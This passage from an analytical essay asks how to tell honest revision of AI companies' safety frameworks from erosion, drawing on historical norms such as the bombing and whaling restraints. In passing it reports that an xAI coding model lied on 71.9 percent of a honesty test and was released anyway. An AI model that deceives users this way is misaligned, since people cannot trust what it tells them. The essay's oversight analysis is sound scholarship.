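These intervals depend heavily on the chosen dates. If British restraint collapsed with the Mannheim raid of December 1940, the redefined targets gave six months' warning instead of 20, and the Coventry yardstick came nine months after the collapse.

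British and German civilians could not read the bombing orders, but outsiders can usually read an AI company's policy, so they can notice a weakened promise much sooner. They may still miss a company that stops keeping a promise without changing its wording.

### Comparing two versions of a framework

A company's own summary of its changes is a poor substitute for comparing the versions of its framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments through 12 pairs of successive framework versions from seven companies. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere.

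Zhu then checked whether companies had made clear in their own accounts what had changed and in which direction. They had not done so for 70 percent of the weakened commitments and 52 percent of the strengthened ones. When an account only had to mention the general type of commitment, the failure rates were nearly equal, at 33 and 30 percent. Companies therefore tended to mention the area of a change without making clear that they had weakened the commitment. The exact percentages are uncertain because language models did much of the coding and all of the independent checks on it, and their ratings often differed on what counted as a full announcement.

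One of Google DeepMind's thresholds originally applied when AI sped up AI development substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. In the next version, the company removed the number and compared progress only with "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Without the number, it is harder to show that a model has crossed the threshold.

The most reliable check is a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic publishes redlines for most of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu counted 86 significant changes in that version. Anthropic's account of the revision did not mention even the type of commitment involved in 27 of them. One of those 27 changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

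Outsiders should also keep dated copies, because the text can change while the version number stays the same. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework without changing the number. The original covered models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but the replacement covered only those that exceed existing capabilities.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) cautions that a company may strengthen its internal practice while simplifying its public documents, or do the opposite. Pressure can also affect how a company reads its test results. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. Comparing versions of a policy would not reveal whether pressure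 had biased those judgments, so someone would need to see the tests.

### Disputes over application and over validity

A rule can also change because people have learned how to apply it. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) distinguishes two kinds of dispute. In a dispute over application, people accept a norm but disagree about whether it covers a situation or what it requires there. In a dispute over validity, they question whether the norm should bind anyone.

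Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that disputes over how a norm applies usually strengthen it, because settling them makes the norm more precise. Disputes over whether the norm is valid tend to weaken it, because once enough people doubt its legitimacy, they stop treating breaches as wrong.

The first example is the responsibility to protect, a norm that UN members accepted in 2005. Under it, other countries should step in when a government fails to protect its people from genocide and similar crimes. When Myanmar's military rulers refused foreign help after a tropical storm, France's foreign minister invoked the norm. Other governments rejected this interpretation, and the dispute clarified that the norm does not cover natural disasters unless the government itself is responsible for mass harm.

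The ban on commercial whaling, agreed in 1982, lost support before compliance collapsed, while catches were still small. Japan defended its hunts as scientific research, which the ban allowed. But from the 1990s, whaling countries and their supporters increasingly attacked the ban itself, arguing that some species were no longer endangered and that Western countries had no right to decide what others ate. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann blame this shift on aggressive campaigns against whaling countries and on the lack of any body that could settle disputes.

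In a later book, *International Norm Disputes*, Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) add that norms stay robust under disputes over their application only if those disputes do not become permanent.

Several recent arguments about AI frameworks are disputes over application, at least in form:

- In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.
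- In February 2026 OpenAI said that certain safeguards for models with high hacking ability were required only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It had no robust way to test for that ability.
- The same month, Google released an upgraded reasoning mode that more than doubled an earlier model's score on a difficult test. Google had promised new evaluations after a "material increase in performance", but at first pointed to those of the earlier model. It later said it had done more.

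Gallagher notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model's release. The whaling ban had the same weakness. If each company settles every question in its own favor, disputes over how the rule applies can continue indefinitely without making it clearer.

Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is closer to a dispute over validity, because it counts against any promise to pause regardless of what rivals do, not just against pausing in one case. The company still accepted that the whole industry should meet stronger standards.

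The bombing record shows a limit of the theory. British and American officials rarely argued in public that attacking civilians was acceptable. They argued about what counted as a military objective, and the definition widened until almost every large German town contained one. This dispute was mostly about how to apply the norm, which may help explain why it recovered after the war, but the norm gave civilians little protection during the fighting.

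One way to tell honest revision from erosion is to check whether the revised rule still prevents the company from doing something it would otherwise want to do. A company that is honestly revising a rule can also explain what it learned about the danger or the test, and its explanation would make sense even if it had no rivals and no release was due. It says which promises it has weakened.

Meta's April 2026 revision meets much of this standard. The company had said it would not release a model with a "high" level of risk. It now allows release if strong evidence shows that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta disclosed this weakening in its change log, which records the switch from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations." The rule still forbids releasing a high-risk model whose safeguards fail to reduce the risk that far.

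### False alarms

In July 1944, Churchill asked for a study of using gas against Germany, but the norm against gas held because his military chiefs, who would have had to use it, advised against it. An observer inside the British government would still have had good reason to expect gas warfare, since Churchill was disputing the norm's validity and judging gas by comparison with the bombing of cities, which had become normal. One leader's private doubts are much weaker evidence of erosion than doubts shared by the people in charge of the weapon.

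A recent warning about OpenAI was a false alarm. The July 2026 AI Safety Index listed it among four companies that had weakened or abandoned promises to pause, and its reviewers described a "moving goalpost". Within weeks, OpenAI halted part of its training. The reviewers were right about the wording of OpenAI's promise, but the wording did not predict what the company would do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the panel includes several people with strong concerns about advanced AI, who may be quicker to see erosion.

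Departures can mislead as well. Some Google employees resigned over Project Maven in 2018, and the company then adopted stricter limits on military work.

The list of eight signs exaggerates the danger because it draws mainly on commitments that collapsed or weakened. The same signs may be common in commitments that survive, where historians have less reason to look for them. In Zhu's data, the company had weakened, removed or moved at least one commitment in all 12 pairs of versions. One weakened clause is therefore poor evidence that a framework will collapse.

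Suppose that 20 of every 100 commitments collapse within two years, and that 18 of those 20 show at least three signs beforehand. If 32 of the 80 survivors also show at least three signs, then only 18 of the 50 commitments that show them collapse, or 36 percent. Someone who studied only the collapsed cases would find at least three signs in 90 percent of them and might expect nearly every commitment with that many to fail. The signs are still useful, since only 2 of the 50 commitments with fewer than three signs collapse. These numbers are invented, and the share of survivors that show the signs is the least certain.

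Counting signs can also mislead because they are not independent. A company that rewrites its whole policy may produce four signs in one day for a single reason.

### Judging one change

Suppose a company has promised not to release a model until outside experts have tried for two weeks to get substantial help with a biological weapon from it and failed. Ten days before a major release, the company replaces this with a promise not to release a model that its own testers judge to give substantially more help than models already on the market. It justifies the change by saying that two rivals already sell models that give such help, but doesn't name them.

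| Sign | Present? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wider exceptions | Yes | The company may release a dangerous model if others on sale are equally dangerous |
| Baseline set by rivals | Yes | The standard now depends on the market |
| Redefined terms | No | The company still defines "substantial" help as before |
| Threshold changed as it binds | Probably | The release is ten days away, but outsiders don't know whether the model would have failed the old test |
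| Missed deadlines | No | Neither version sets one |
| Unverified claims | Partly | Nobody can check the claim about the rivals, but the company changed the rule before breaking it |
| Authority moves | Yes | Employees replace outside experts |
| Objectors removed | Unknown | Departures may become public only months later |

The first two signs come from the same edit, so they should count as one. The move from outside experts to employees and the timing are separate signs. Together, the three are strong evidence that the commitment is eroding.

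The company's explanation also suggests that the commitment is eroding. Its argument about rivals would excuse any future model too, as long as something equally dangerous was on sale. If it had argued instead that two weeks was too short to find anything useful, it would have been disputing how to apply the rule.

If published tests showed that the two rivals' models gave the same help to the same people, the new release might add little danger, and the company might be right to go ahead. But its commitment would still have eroded, because whether it limits the company now depends on what others do.

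The company could have revised its commitment honestly by keeping the absolute standard and the outside experts, proposing a better test several months ahead, and publishing a redline. It could also have required the model due in ten days to pass the old test first.
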